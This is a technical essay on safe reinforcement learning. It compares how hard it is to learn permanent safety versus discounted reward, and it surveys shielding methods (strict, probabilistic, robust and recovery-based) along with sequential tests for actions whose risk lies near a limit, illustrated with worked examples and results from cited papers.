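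Alur and colleagues relate the problem to a lack of robustness, in which a tiny error in the estimated probabilities can change which policy is safest. Suppose a robot stands on a perfectly safe spot, and its only alternative is a jump that always fails, so it should stay. Now suppose its model wrongly gives a one-in-a-billion chance that it slips off the spot on each step, and the same chance that the jump succeeds. Over an unlimited future, the model predicts certain damage if the robot stays and a small chance of avoiding it if the robot jumps. The best policy in the model is therefore to jump, which in reality is always fatal. With discounted rewards, by contrast, a small enough error in the model can reduce the value the learner obtains only slightly.

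### Why discounted reward escapes

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a general condition that explains the difference. An objective assigns a score to every endless run. It is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC guarantee, although N need not be polynomial.

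Discounted reward can be approximated from a finite number of steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, everything after the 44th step adds less than 0.1 to the total, so a learner that tolerates an error of 0.1 can treat the endless problem as one of 44 steps. The objective "never reach q" gives each run a score of 1 or 0, and two runs that agree for a million steps can still differ by 1. However long the horizon, ignoring the steps after it can therefore cause an error of 1.

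Yang and colleagues also prove that an objective is PAC-learnable if a computer can calculate its score to any desired accuracy. The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so proving that "never reach q" is not PAC-learnable still requires the mirror-image MDPs.

Reward loses its advantage over safety when it is not discounted. A designer can write a safety requirement as a long-run average reward, for example by giving a reward of 1 on every step until the first damage and 0 from then on. A policy's expected average is then its probability of never causing damage. Alur and colleagues conclude that no PAC algorithm exists for long-run average rewards either. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) does give a PAC algorithm for this objective, but the algorithm relies on a known lower bound on p_min.

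The theorem therefore distinguishes objectives that give almost no weight to the distant future from those that give it more. Under the theorem, safety is harder to learn than value because designers usually discount future rewards but do not discount a ban on damage. If they gave a reward a million steps away as much weight as the next one, learning values would also require outside knowledge.

### A finite wait with no known end

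The theorem is consistent with Castellano and colleagues' finite detection time. Their bound depends on p_min, so it is finite in every environment, but no single N works for all environments.

Suppose a learner in the mirror-image MDPs can draw samples from g as often as it likes, and marks an action as unsafe once it has led to q, where damage is certain. If p is one in a million, the learner's table is almost certainly still wrong after a thousand tries and almost certainly right after ten million. But after a thousand tries it has usually seen the same results it would have seen if the action were perfectly safe, so it has no rule for when to stop. If it keeps testing forever, it will be right from some point on, but if it stops, it risks being wrong and cannot calculate the size of that risk.

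### When to stop testing

A known p_min provides a stopping rule, as with the coin whose probability of heads is either zero or at least 0.01. The learner can rule out immediate damage with confidence 1 − δ after n clean tries, meaning tries without damage, if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p_{min})}$$

| Smallest possible damage probability | Clean tries for 95% confidence | Clean tries for 99% confidence |
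|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.000001 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The rule of three approximates the 95% column. If n independent trials produce no failure, the probability of failure is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996, and the approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

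The rule of three does not require knowing p_min, but it gives only an upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit shrinks as n grows without ever reaching zero. If p_min is known, the limit eventually falls below the smallest failure probability that an unsafe action could have, which leaves zero as the only possible value below the limit. A finite amount of data can then support a claim about an unlimited future.

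The 95% is how often the test catches an unsafe action, not the probability that an action that passed is safe. Out of 1,000 actions that each cause damage with probability 0.01, about 50 would pass a test of 299 tries. For 95% confidence in a whole table, a learner must therefore test each entry more strictly and see every possible next state. For a table of the simulated robot's size, this takes about 2,200 tries per pair instead of 299.

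Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, use the same reasoning to judge whether a random process is stuck. In their example, a run either reaches a target or enters a pair of states and moves back and forth between them. The probability of reaching the target is 0.5 if the pair has no exit, but 1 if a transition leads from the pair to the target, however rarely it occurs. With p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to each of the two states are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that there is no exit. Observing the run this way takes much less computation than an earlier method, which calculated the length of the runs in advance from p_min and the number of states. The computation that method needed grew exponentially with the number of states.

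### What restores a guarantee, and what it costs

Daca and colleagues consider knowing p_min, the smallest probability in the system, a light assumption in many realistic cases. Chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates, and engineers who have described a system in a modelling language can read the smallest probability directly from the description. Certification then takes about 3/p_min clean tries for each action, and more for a whole table. If the true smallest probability is lower than the assumed one, the certificate may be wrong, and the error probably won't show up in the data.

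**Known support.** A learner that knows how many next states each action has can stop looking for new ones once it has seen them all. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) measures how much this helps. Its algorithm returns an interval that, with high probability, contains the best achievable probability of reaching a target. One version is given only p_min, and the other is also given the number of next states for each action. Both versions ran for up to 30 minutes on 16 standard test problems, including models of network protocols. The table gives the widths of the intervals for five of them. A width of 1 means that the algorithm has learned nothing about the probability.

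| Test problem | States | Interval width, p_min only | Interval width, number of next states also known |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.059 | 0.00007 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.17 | 0.009 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0.87 | 0 |
| philosophers-3 | 956 | 1 | 0 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 1 | 0.006 |

When Ashok and colleagues' algorithm was given only p_min, the width of its interval was below 0.1 on 6 of the 16 problems and stayed at 1 on 5. When it was also given the number of next states, the width was below 0.1 on all 16. Even with p_min alone, it was a large improvement on an earlier PAC algorithm, which would have needed about 10³³⁸ steps on the 272-state problem before updating its first estimate. Yang and colleagues call the newer algorithm's guarantee best-effort because it can stop at any time and return a correct interval, but nobody can promise in advance that the interval will be narrow.

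Knowledge of the support can also give a PAC guarantee of permanent safety for systems with continuous states. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) study systems with known equations of motion and random disturbances whose possible range is known but whose probabilities are not. They prove that some starting state has a positive chance of staying in the safe region forever if and only if the region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that the system, once inside, never leaves, whatever disturbances occur.

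This splits the problem of staying safe forever into two parts. The robust invariant set is computed from the system's equations and the range of disturbances, without samples. Samples are needed only to show that the system is likely to reach this set within a fixed number of steps without first leaving the safe region. If the procedure finds a certificate, then with confidence 1 − δ the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε. It may find none, and then there is no guarantee.

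The goal "avoid q for H steps" is finitary, so it has a PAC guarantee without any knowledge of the environment. In a simple case, if the learner has tried an action n times without damage, the rule of three bounds the risk over H further uses at about 3H/n with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% over 1,000 uses therefore takes about 300,000 tries without damage. Finding the best policy for H steps takes more. In the algorithm that Yang and colleagues use for their proof, the number of samples grows with H³ for a fine tolerance, so doubling the horizon takes eight times as many. The guarantee also doesn't cover step H + 1. Wu and colleagues note that guarantees of this kind depend on the horizon and do not by themselves extend to an unlimited one.

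**A discounted safety objective.** In geometric LTL, a variant of linear temporal logic that Littman and co-authors proposed in 2017, each "always" or "eventually" expires after a random number of steps. "Always avoid q" means "avoid q until that number of steps has passed". Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in 2023 that such objectives are PAC-learnable.

However, this changes the question. Suppose the clock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of running out on each step, and a policy has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing damage on each step. The policy satisfies the discounted objective with probability 0.999, but over an unlimited future it is certain to cause damage. The discounted objective is reasonable for a machine that will be scrapped after a few thousand steps. For one that will run for years, the designer must make the clock slower, which makes learning take longer.

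**Convergence in the limit.** A learner can also drop the fixed N and guarantee only that its policies will eventually be good. In 2021 Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm could do this for all LTL objectives. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) credits Le and co-authors with the first such algorithm, in 2024, and gives a stronger result for objectives that require reaching a target.

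In stage k, their algorithm guesses that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and collects enough samples for a PAC guarantee under that assumption, allowing an error of 1/2ᵏ in the value of the policy and a 1/2ᵏ chance of failure. The guess eventually falls below the true p_min, and the guarantee is valid from then on. The permitted error also eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within that error must be optimal. Because the chances of failure add up to a finite number, with probability one only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage the algorithm outputs only optimal policies.

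The learner never knows that it has passed this stage. Palasamudram and colleagues give a formula for the smallest possible gap between policies, but for an MDP with three states, two actions and probabilities in whole percentages, it guarantees a gap of only about 4 × 10⁻³⁰. The permitted error does not fall below that until stage 98.

In practice the algorithm did much better, choosing good policies long before it could show that they were good. On nine benchmarks, the success rate of the learned policy settled at stage 2 in the median case. On one of them, the Dining Philosophers problem, the upper and lower bounds on the best possible success rate did not begin to converge until around stage 16.

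Palasamudram and colleagues argue that their result extends to every LTL objective, including "never reach q". To avoid damage forever, a policy must reach a part of the MDP where it can avoid damage with certainty, which is a "reach a target" problem. As with the barrier function, the set of states in that part depends only on the support.

### Is it a fair objection?

The impossibility result does not refute Castellano and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem is about detecting unsafe actions and the impossibility result is about certifying that actions are safe. Detection does not take unlimited trials, but certification does unless the learner has outside knowledge. Detection may be enough if the learner can keep marking unsafe actions while it is in use and can survive the first damage from each. It is not enough if someone has to sign off a finished policy that must never cause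 damage.

The objection is also weaker over a limited future than it first appears. Suppose an action passes N clean tries and the learner then uses it M more times. For any damage probability p, the chance that the action passes the test and then causes damage is

$$(1-p)^N\left[1-(1-p)^M\right]$$

If M is a hundredth of N, there is at most a 0.4% chance, whatever p is, that an action will pass N trials without damage and then cause damage in the next M uses. An action dangerous enough to cause damage that soon would probably have failed the test, and one safe enough to pass is unlikely to cause damage that soon. The worst case rises to 25% if M equals N, and to almost 95% if M is 100 times N. So a learner that doesn't know p_min can still usefully bound the risk of each action it tests this way, over a future much shorter than its past.

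Comparing permanent safety with discounted reward is only partly fair. Safety becomes PAC-learnable when it is discounted, and reward becomes unlearnable without outside knowledge when its discount is removed, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a yes-or-no quantity is harder to learn than a number. But designers do want a permanent ban on damage, and they are usually content with discounted reward. For these goals, safety requires one more assumption than reward does, and even then, ruling out a very rare danger takes more tries than roughly estimating value.

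The value of an extra assumption depends on whether anyone can justify it. A chemist can calculate p_min from the reaction rates, but there is no comparable way to get it for a robot's surroundings. In Castellano and colleagues' grid, a heading might cause a collision from only a small part of a cell, and that part could be arbitrarily small. Knowing the support gives a stronger guarantee, but anyone who can list every possible outcome of every action and say which outcomes are damaging can find the safe actions by searching a graph, without any trials.

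## The case for supplying a safety check from outside: shielding

Shielding identifies the safe actions before the learner starts acting. Designers write down a safety rule and a rough model of the environment, a program works out which actions respect the rule, and the learner looks for reward only among those actions. The learner can therefore learn without ever taking an unsafe action. Whether this makes safe actions easier to identify than valuable ones depends on how much the designers must know in advance and where that knowledge comes from.

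*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shielding into reinforcement learning. Bloem and co-authors had proposed shields two years earlier as a way to enforce rules on running systems in general. A shield enforces its rule both during and after training, whereas the learner of Castellano and colleagues can mark something as unsafe only after suffering damage.

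### Building a shield

Suppose a robot works on a hillside with five places: home, an icy path, a shelter, a slope and a ledge. On the ledge, its only action ends in a fall. The robot must never fall, and it must never spend more than two steps in a row on the ice. Alshiekh and colleagues use a similar limit in one of their experiments, where a robot may stay on a bomb for at most two consecutive steps.

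The program first turns the rule into an automaton, a small set of memory states with instructions for moving between them. Here the automaton counts consecutive steps on the ice, because the robot's position alone doesn't show whether the next step will break the rule. The program then combines the automaton with an abstract model, which lists the places each action can lead to but gives no probabilities. The result is called the product. With five places and counts of 0, 1 and 2, there are 15 combinations of place and count, but only six can occur, because the count is 1 or 2 on the ice and 0 everywhere else.

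Next, the program treats the environment as an opponent in a game. The robot picks an action, and the opponent picks any of that action's possible outcomes. The robot wins if it can follow the rule forever, however the opponent plays. Replacing chance with an opponent doesn't change the result, because the rule allows no violation, however unlikely.

To solve the game, the program works backwards from the violations and removes every situation in which the robot's side cannot be sure of winning. It removes the ledge first, because the only action there ends in a fall. It then removes the slope, because going ahead leads to the ledge and going back may do so. It stops there, because each of the four remaining situations has at least one action that cannot lead outside these four. They form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region.

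| Situation | Action | Possible next situations | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | stay | home | yes |
| Home | ahead | ice, first step | yes |
| Ice, first step | back | home | yes |
| Ice, first step | ahead | shelter, or ice for a second step | yes |
| Ice, second step | back | home | yes |
| Ice, second step | ahead | shelter, or ice for a third step | no |
| Shelter | stay | shelter | yes |
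| Shelter | back | ice, first step | yes |
| Shelter | ahead | slope | no |
| Slope | back | shelter, or ledge | no |
| Slope | ahead | ledge | no |
| Ledge | ahead | fall | no |

The robot is allowed to go ahead on the ice on the first step because it can still turn back if it slips, but it is not allowed to go ahead on the second step. The layers in Castellano and colleagues' proof follow the same backward order.

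Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is correct, because an allowed action cannot lead out of the winning region. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, taking that action would risk a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. The real environment may be milder, in which case the shield blocks a safe action.

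### Filtering choices or correcting them

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses. A preemptive shield acts before the choice, giving the learner a list of allowed actions on each step. The learner then faces an ordinary MDP without the unsafe actions, so algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge. But the learner must be able to see the shield's memory. On the ice, it has to know whether it is on its first or second step, because that decides whether it can go ahead.

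A post-posed shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. This also works for a finished policy that was trained without a shield. During training, the learner never carries out the unsafe action it proposed, so designers have to decide what reward to assign to that action. They can penalize it or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. A penalty does not guarantee that the final policy avoids the action, and the replacement's reward gives the learner no reason to avoid it, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

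Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield picks the first allowed one. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only the version with three ranked actions and no penalties found the best path. Versions with a single proposed action or with penalties settled on worse paths.

Correcting shields can hurt performance because a replacement action only has to be safe, and the learner must still work out which safe action is best. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) note that a shield stepping in at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck without finishing its task. Their shield checks several steps ahead. If the learner's plan fails the check, the program simulates the next steps with the shield switched on, updates its value estimates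 and picks a promising safe action.

### Why checking can need a smaller model than valuing

Jin and colleagues define the model needed for a strict safety check as a list of possible transitions, without probabilities or rewards. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear.

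The game for this rule has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the water is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3. The shield needs only the limits on the flows. The reward depends on the heater's energy use, which varies with the water level in a way that the designers do not know, so the learner has to find it out by trial.

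Leaving the reward out of a model can also remove most of its states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) studies the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A model of the score must record which dots are left, and every dot doubles the number of states. A model of collisions needs only the positions of the player and the ghosts, and whose turn it is. For one maze, the full model has about 10⁵⁰ states and the collision model about 10¹², a difference that about 126 dots would produce.

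In Pac-Man, learning which actions are safe is a smaller task than learning their value, which strengthens the case that safety is easier to learn. Comparing samples per state-action pair misses this difference because it treats the two tasks as equally large. Even a learner that had to discover the dangers itself could use a smaller model that leaves out the dots, provided it was told that the dots don't affect collisions.

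The shield and the learner can also use different observations. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a neural network steers a car using its position and heading, while the shield receives only which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the learner sees the screen and the shield uses the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers on board. The experimenters read those three numbers directly from the game's simulator, whereas a real submarine would need reliable sensors for them.

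### What the designers have to supply

The model must include everything that can happen. It may include more, which only makes the shield stricter. If the hillside model wrongly included a slide from the shelter to the slope, the program would remove the shelter, and the shield would needlessly keep the robot away from it. Leaving out a real outcome is worse. If the model omitted the slip on the ice, the shield would let the robot go ahead on its second step, and sooner or later the robot would break the rule.

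The guarantee does not cover cases where the environment does something that the model excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won in those cases, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. They call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because without a model nothing could determine which actions are allowed.

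For a strict ban, a correct list of possible outcomes is therefore enough. Knowing these outcomes (the support) also makes permanent safety learnable with a PAC guarantee. Shielding does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues, because it assumes knowledge that their learner lacks. It is useful in practice because people often have that knowledge. An engineer can usually give the maximum flow through a valve, but may not know how energy use varies with the water level.

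The model must also be small enough to compute on. Alshiekh and colleagues needed a few seconds for simple grids, but 10¹² states are too many to handle at once. Jansen and colleagues therefore look only ten steps ahead, treat each ghost separately and ignore ghosts too far away to reach the player in that time. Their largest maze still took about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

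### Allowing some risk brings the probabilities back

A strict shield blocks every action that might lead to damage, however unlikely. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested one in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, where it allowed only 2% of the choices of an agent trained purely for reward. Where every action carries some risk, a strict shield blocks them all.

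Probabilistic shields tolerate some risk, so they need numerical probabilities. Jansen and colleagues compute, for each action, the lowest probability of damage that the learner can achieve after taking it. Their shield compares this with the safest action in the same state and allows action a if

$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(a) \le \min_{a'} \text{risk}(a')$$

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action.

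One test of shielding used Pac-Man, with 300 training episodes. The ghosts moved at random, with probabilities that a program had estimated from their moves in small mazes.

| Maze and number of ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 584 s | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 1,072 s | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 3,681 s | 1% | 7% |
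| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 19,941 s | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the average score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. Jansen and colleagues limit how far the shield looks ahead partly because errors in the estimated ghost behaviour accumulate over more steps.

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the learner faces two optional gambles, each with a 10% chance of damage, followed by a 10% risk that it cannot avoid. If the limit for the run is 20%, the learner may take either gamble, for a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 19%, but not both, which would raise the risk to 27.1%. Whether the second gamble is acceptable depends on whether the learner took the first, so the current state alone does not give a shield enough information to decide.

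Remembering the past does not solve the problem completely. Suppose a fair coin sends the learner to room 1 or room 2, each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the risk of death must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both makes death certain. When the learner picks the fatal action in room 1, whether the shield needs to block it depends on what the learner would have done in room 2, which it did not visit. If the shield blocks the action, it may interfere with an acceptable policy. If it allows the action, it must block the fatal action in room 2 on other runs, and so interfere with the acceptable policy that takes the fatal action only there.

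Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and allow every acceptable policy. At a limit of zero, the strict shield does both, so a list of safe actions is enough.

They therefore build shields that guarantee the limit but allow only some of the acceptable policies. The shield starts strict and adds choices the agent has tried, one at a time, as long as even the worst policy allowed after each addition meets the limit. In the two-room example, it permits whichever fatal action the agent tried first and refuses the other. In the corridor, with a limit of 10%, the version that updates between runs allowed about 20% of the agent's choices, ten times as many as the strict shield. All these calculations assume the designers know every transition probability exactly.

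### Shields built from uncertain estimates

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the probabilities have to be estimated from samples, a shield that treats the estimates as exact can fail. The paper instead replaces each estimate with an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence, and shields against every model that fits the intervals.

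The shield tracks a budget, which is the probability of damage that the learner may still incur. It starts at the limit for the whole run. On each step, the learner chooses an action and a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets must not exceed the current one, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. A state in which the rule is already broken uses a budget of 1. Every other state must receive at least the lowest risk that the learner can guarantee from there.

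Suppose the limit on total risk is 10%, and a risky action caused damage in 2 of 100 tries and otherwise led to a harmless place. The estimated risk is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. A shield that used the estimate would leave the learner a budget v for later risk, where 0.02 + 0.98v = 0.10, so v is about 8.2%. If the true risk were 7%, a learner that used this whole budget would have a total risk of 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.082, or about 14.6%. The robust shield uses 7% instead and leaves a budget of only about 3.2%, which keeps the total within 10%. If the true risk is 2%, the total is about 5%, and about half of the allowed risk goes unused.

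If the true probabilities lie in the intervals, the worst case that the shield allows for is at least as bad as the truth, so the budget cannot rise on average. Damage corresponds to a budget of 1, so its probability cannot exceed the starting budget. Every policy that follows the shield therefore respects the limit, both during reward learning and afterwards.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove a converse, that every policy that is safe for all models in the intervals has a counterpart that the shield permits and that earns nearly the same reward. The reward is exactly the same if the shield uses the exact lowest risks. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, because the learner has to divide its budget in advance. In the two-room example, the learner assigns a budget of 1 to one room and 0 to the other before the coin toss, so the shield already has the budget for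 the room the learner does not visit.

The experiments used two variants each of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs and a version of Pac-Man. The program drew 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair from a simulator and used an overall confidence level of 95%. In every test where the program could build a robust shield, the shield met the required safety level. With few samples, the program sometimes could not build one, because the intervals were too wide to prove any policy safe enough. The shields built on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently fell short of the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. As the number of samples grew, the robust shields became less cautious, and their rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

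Each evaluation ran for only 15 episodes, and a policy that broke the rule in 1% of episodes would complete all 15 without a violation about 86% of the time. The experiments are therefore better evidence that shields built on estimates fail than that robust shields always work. The proof is better support for the second claim.

The method also needs outside knowledge. Samples alone cannot rule out an outcome that has never appeared, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that either the support or p_min is known. They need a generative model as well. The shield protects the learner while it learns about rewards, but the samples for the shield come from a simulator, where damage has no real consequences.

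*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) does not use the generative model. The learner knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, and it collects its data while acting under the shield. The program periodically recomputes the shield as the estimates improve. Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action because the risk could be 30%, while an optimistic one allows it because the risk could be 10%.

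If a robust shield blocks the action, the learner stops collecting data about it, so the interval may never narrow, even if more data would have shown the action to be acceptable. An optimistic shield avoids this, but the learner then takes real risks to collect data. Estimating one probability to within ten percentage points takes about 185 tries at 95% confidence with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. Estimating it to within one percentage point takes about 18,400. Once the limit is above zero, building a shield from data requires the same kind of averaging that makes action values slow to learn.

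### Relying on a way back to safety

Robots with continuous positions and speeds have no finite table of states on which to solve a game. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead uses a backup controller, a simple program that can keep the system inside a known safe set forever. The learner may leave this set as long as the backup controller could bring it back.

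Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the learner took the action and the backup controller then took over for N steps. The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses past observations to estimate a quantity and the uncertainty of that estimate. Around each predicted state, the shield draws an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with very high probability, such as 0.99999. If every ellipsoid avoids the forbidden states and the last one lies entirely in the safe set, the learner's action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup controller acts.

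The probability of failure over a whole run is at most the sum of the failure probabilities permitted at each step, so keeping this bound low over a long run requires a very small limit at each step. Estimating such small risks by simulating the future many times would be slow. One check with a permitted failure probability of 1 in 100,000 and 99% confidence would take about 460,000 simulated futures without a failure, by the formula that Goodall and Belardinelli quote (their paper says 46,000, which doesn't match the formula).

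The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The designers must supply the backup controller and a safe set in which it works, and they must know the range of possible disturbances. The system must respond smoothly to small changes, the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates must be accurate, and the predicted states must be close to normally distributed. Some methods give weaker guarantees under weaker assumptions. For example, *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) filters actions with a learned model but bounds only the average rate of damage.

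Goodall and Belardinelli tested the recovery-based shield on ten control tasks, with five training runs for each. At the end of training, the shield kept the system safe in every test. Their comparison included a shield given the exact dynamics and run without noise, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits only the expected cost.

| Task | Return, recovery-based shield | Return, shield with exact dynamics | Return, CPO | Probability of a safe run, CPO |
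|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole while moving | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152.0 | 98.0% |
| Driving an underpowered car uphill | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 | 99.5% |
| Steering round an obstacle, harder version | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 93.9% |
| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% |

In seven of the ten tasks, the recovery-based shield had the highest return among the methods that were always safe, though it tied in two of the seven and results varied widely between runs. In the pole task, its return was about a fifth of CPO's.

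The system had a perfect safety record only at the end of training. It broke the rules early on, when the Gaussian process had little data and its uncertainty estimates were inaccurate. The proof assumes that these estimates are already accurate, but the learner has to act in the real system to make them so. The designers' knowledge therefore provides a way back to safety, but the learner still has to learn the dynamics early in training, without the proof's guarantee.

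Shielding depends heavily on the backup controller. With the hopping robot, which has 11 state variables, the shield intervened on every step, so the backup controller made every decision. The robot collected the full reward of 1,000 for staying upright over 1,000 steps, but it never hopped forwards. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the controller and the small size of its verified safe set, and describe finding large enough sets for such robots as an open problem.

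## Does the advantage survive when some risk is allowed?

A shield that tolerates some risk needs estimated probabilities, and a learner gets those by averaging, just as it gets its estimates of reward. Safety may therefore be easier to learn only when the tolerance is zero. Castellano and colleagues give another reason for the advantage, the "logical (safe/unsafe) nature" of the question. Problems that allow some risk can separate the two explanations, because the answer is still yes or no but the limit is above zero. The advantage should survive in these problems if it comes from the form of the answer, but shrink if it comes from the zero limit.

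### A yes-or-no answer can be expensive

The question of which action is best also has a discrete answer, and a learner can reach it after a finite wait on average. A finite wait is therefore not unique to learning which actions are safe. In the ledge example, going right has a slightly higher average reward than going left. If a learner keeps trying both, the probability that the observed averages are in the wrong order after n tries of each shrinks exponentially with n. The average wait until the order is correct for good is therefore finite, just like the average wait until the learner has found the last unsafe action. If the two actions had the same average reward, the order would never settle, but either answer would be correct.

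It takes thousands of tries to tell the left and right actions apart by their value, because a reward of 1 is almost as likely after one as after the other. If no risk of damage is allowed, a single damaging event is enough to show that an action is unsafe. If the limit is a 10% chance of damage, one event is not enough, because actions within the limit can cause damage too.

### Testing an action against a limit

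When some risk is allowed, Castellano and colleagues replace the rule of deleting an arm the first time it causes damage with Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which chooses between two hypotheses while the data are still coming in. The designer picks a limit μ on the damage probability, a safety margin m and an error rate α. For each arm, the test compares the hypothesis that the damage probability is at most μ − m with the hypothesis that it is above μ.

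The learner keeps a score for each arm. The score is the logarithm of how much more probable the arm's results would be with a damage probability of μ than with one of μ − m. If the arm has caused damage in k of n pulls, the score is

$$\Lambda = k\,\ln\frac{\mu}{\mu-m} \;-\; (n-k)\,\ln\frac{1-\mu+m}{1-\mu}$$

The learner deletes the arm when the score reaches ln(1/α). With μ = 0.1, m = 0.05 and α = 0.05, each damaging event adds 0.69, each harmless pull subtracts 0.054, and the threshold is 3.0. Five damaging events in a row are enough to delete an arm. An arm that causes damage 10% of the time gains about 0.021 per pull on average, so its score slowly rises to the threshold. An arm that causes damage 5% of the time loses about 0.017 per pull on average, and its score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold.

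Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of pulls needed to delete an unsafe arm by

$$1+\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\,\mu-m)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(\mu,\,\mu-m)=\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\mu-m}+(1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu+m}$$

The denominator is the average gain per pull for an arm exactly at the limit. For small margins it is close to m²/(2μ(1 − μ)), so the number of pulls grows with the inverse square of the margin. The next table gives the bound for a limit of 0.1 and an error rate of 0.05 and, for comparison, the number of pulls needed to estimate a damage probability of 0.1 to within m with 95% confidence.

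| Margin m | Bound on pulls to delete an unsafe arm | Pulls to estimate the damage probability to within m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 146 | 138 |
| 0.02 | 1,180 | 860 |
| 0.01 | 5,070 | 3,460 |
| 0.001 | 536,000 | 346,000 |

Deciding whether an arm is over the limit takes about as much data as measuring its risk. The published bound is slightly too low for arms just over the limit, because the last damaging event usually makes the score overshoot the threshold. Allowing for this raises 146 to at most 179, and 5,070 to about 5,250.

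The test takes many pulls only when an arm is close to the limit. An arm that causes damage half the time gains 0.32 per pull, so with m = 0.05 the learner deletes it after 12 pulls or fewer on average. Similarly, a learner comparing rewards can quickly tell an excellent arm from a terrible one. Zero tolerance reduces the number of pulls needed to detect a small difference. An arm with a damage probability of 0.01 is one percentage point worse than a safe one, and it takes 100 pulls on average to expose. Telling 0.10 from 0.09, also one percentage point apart, takes about 5,000.

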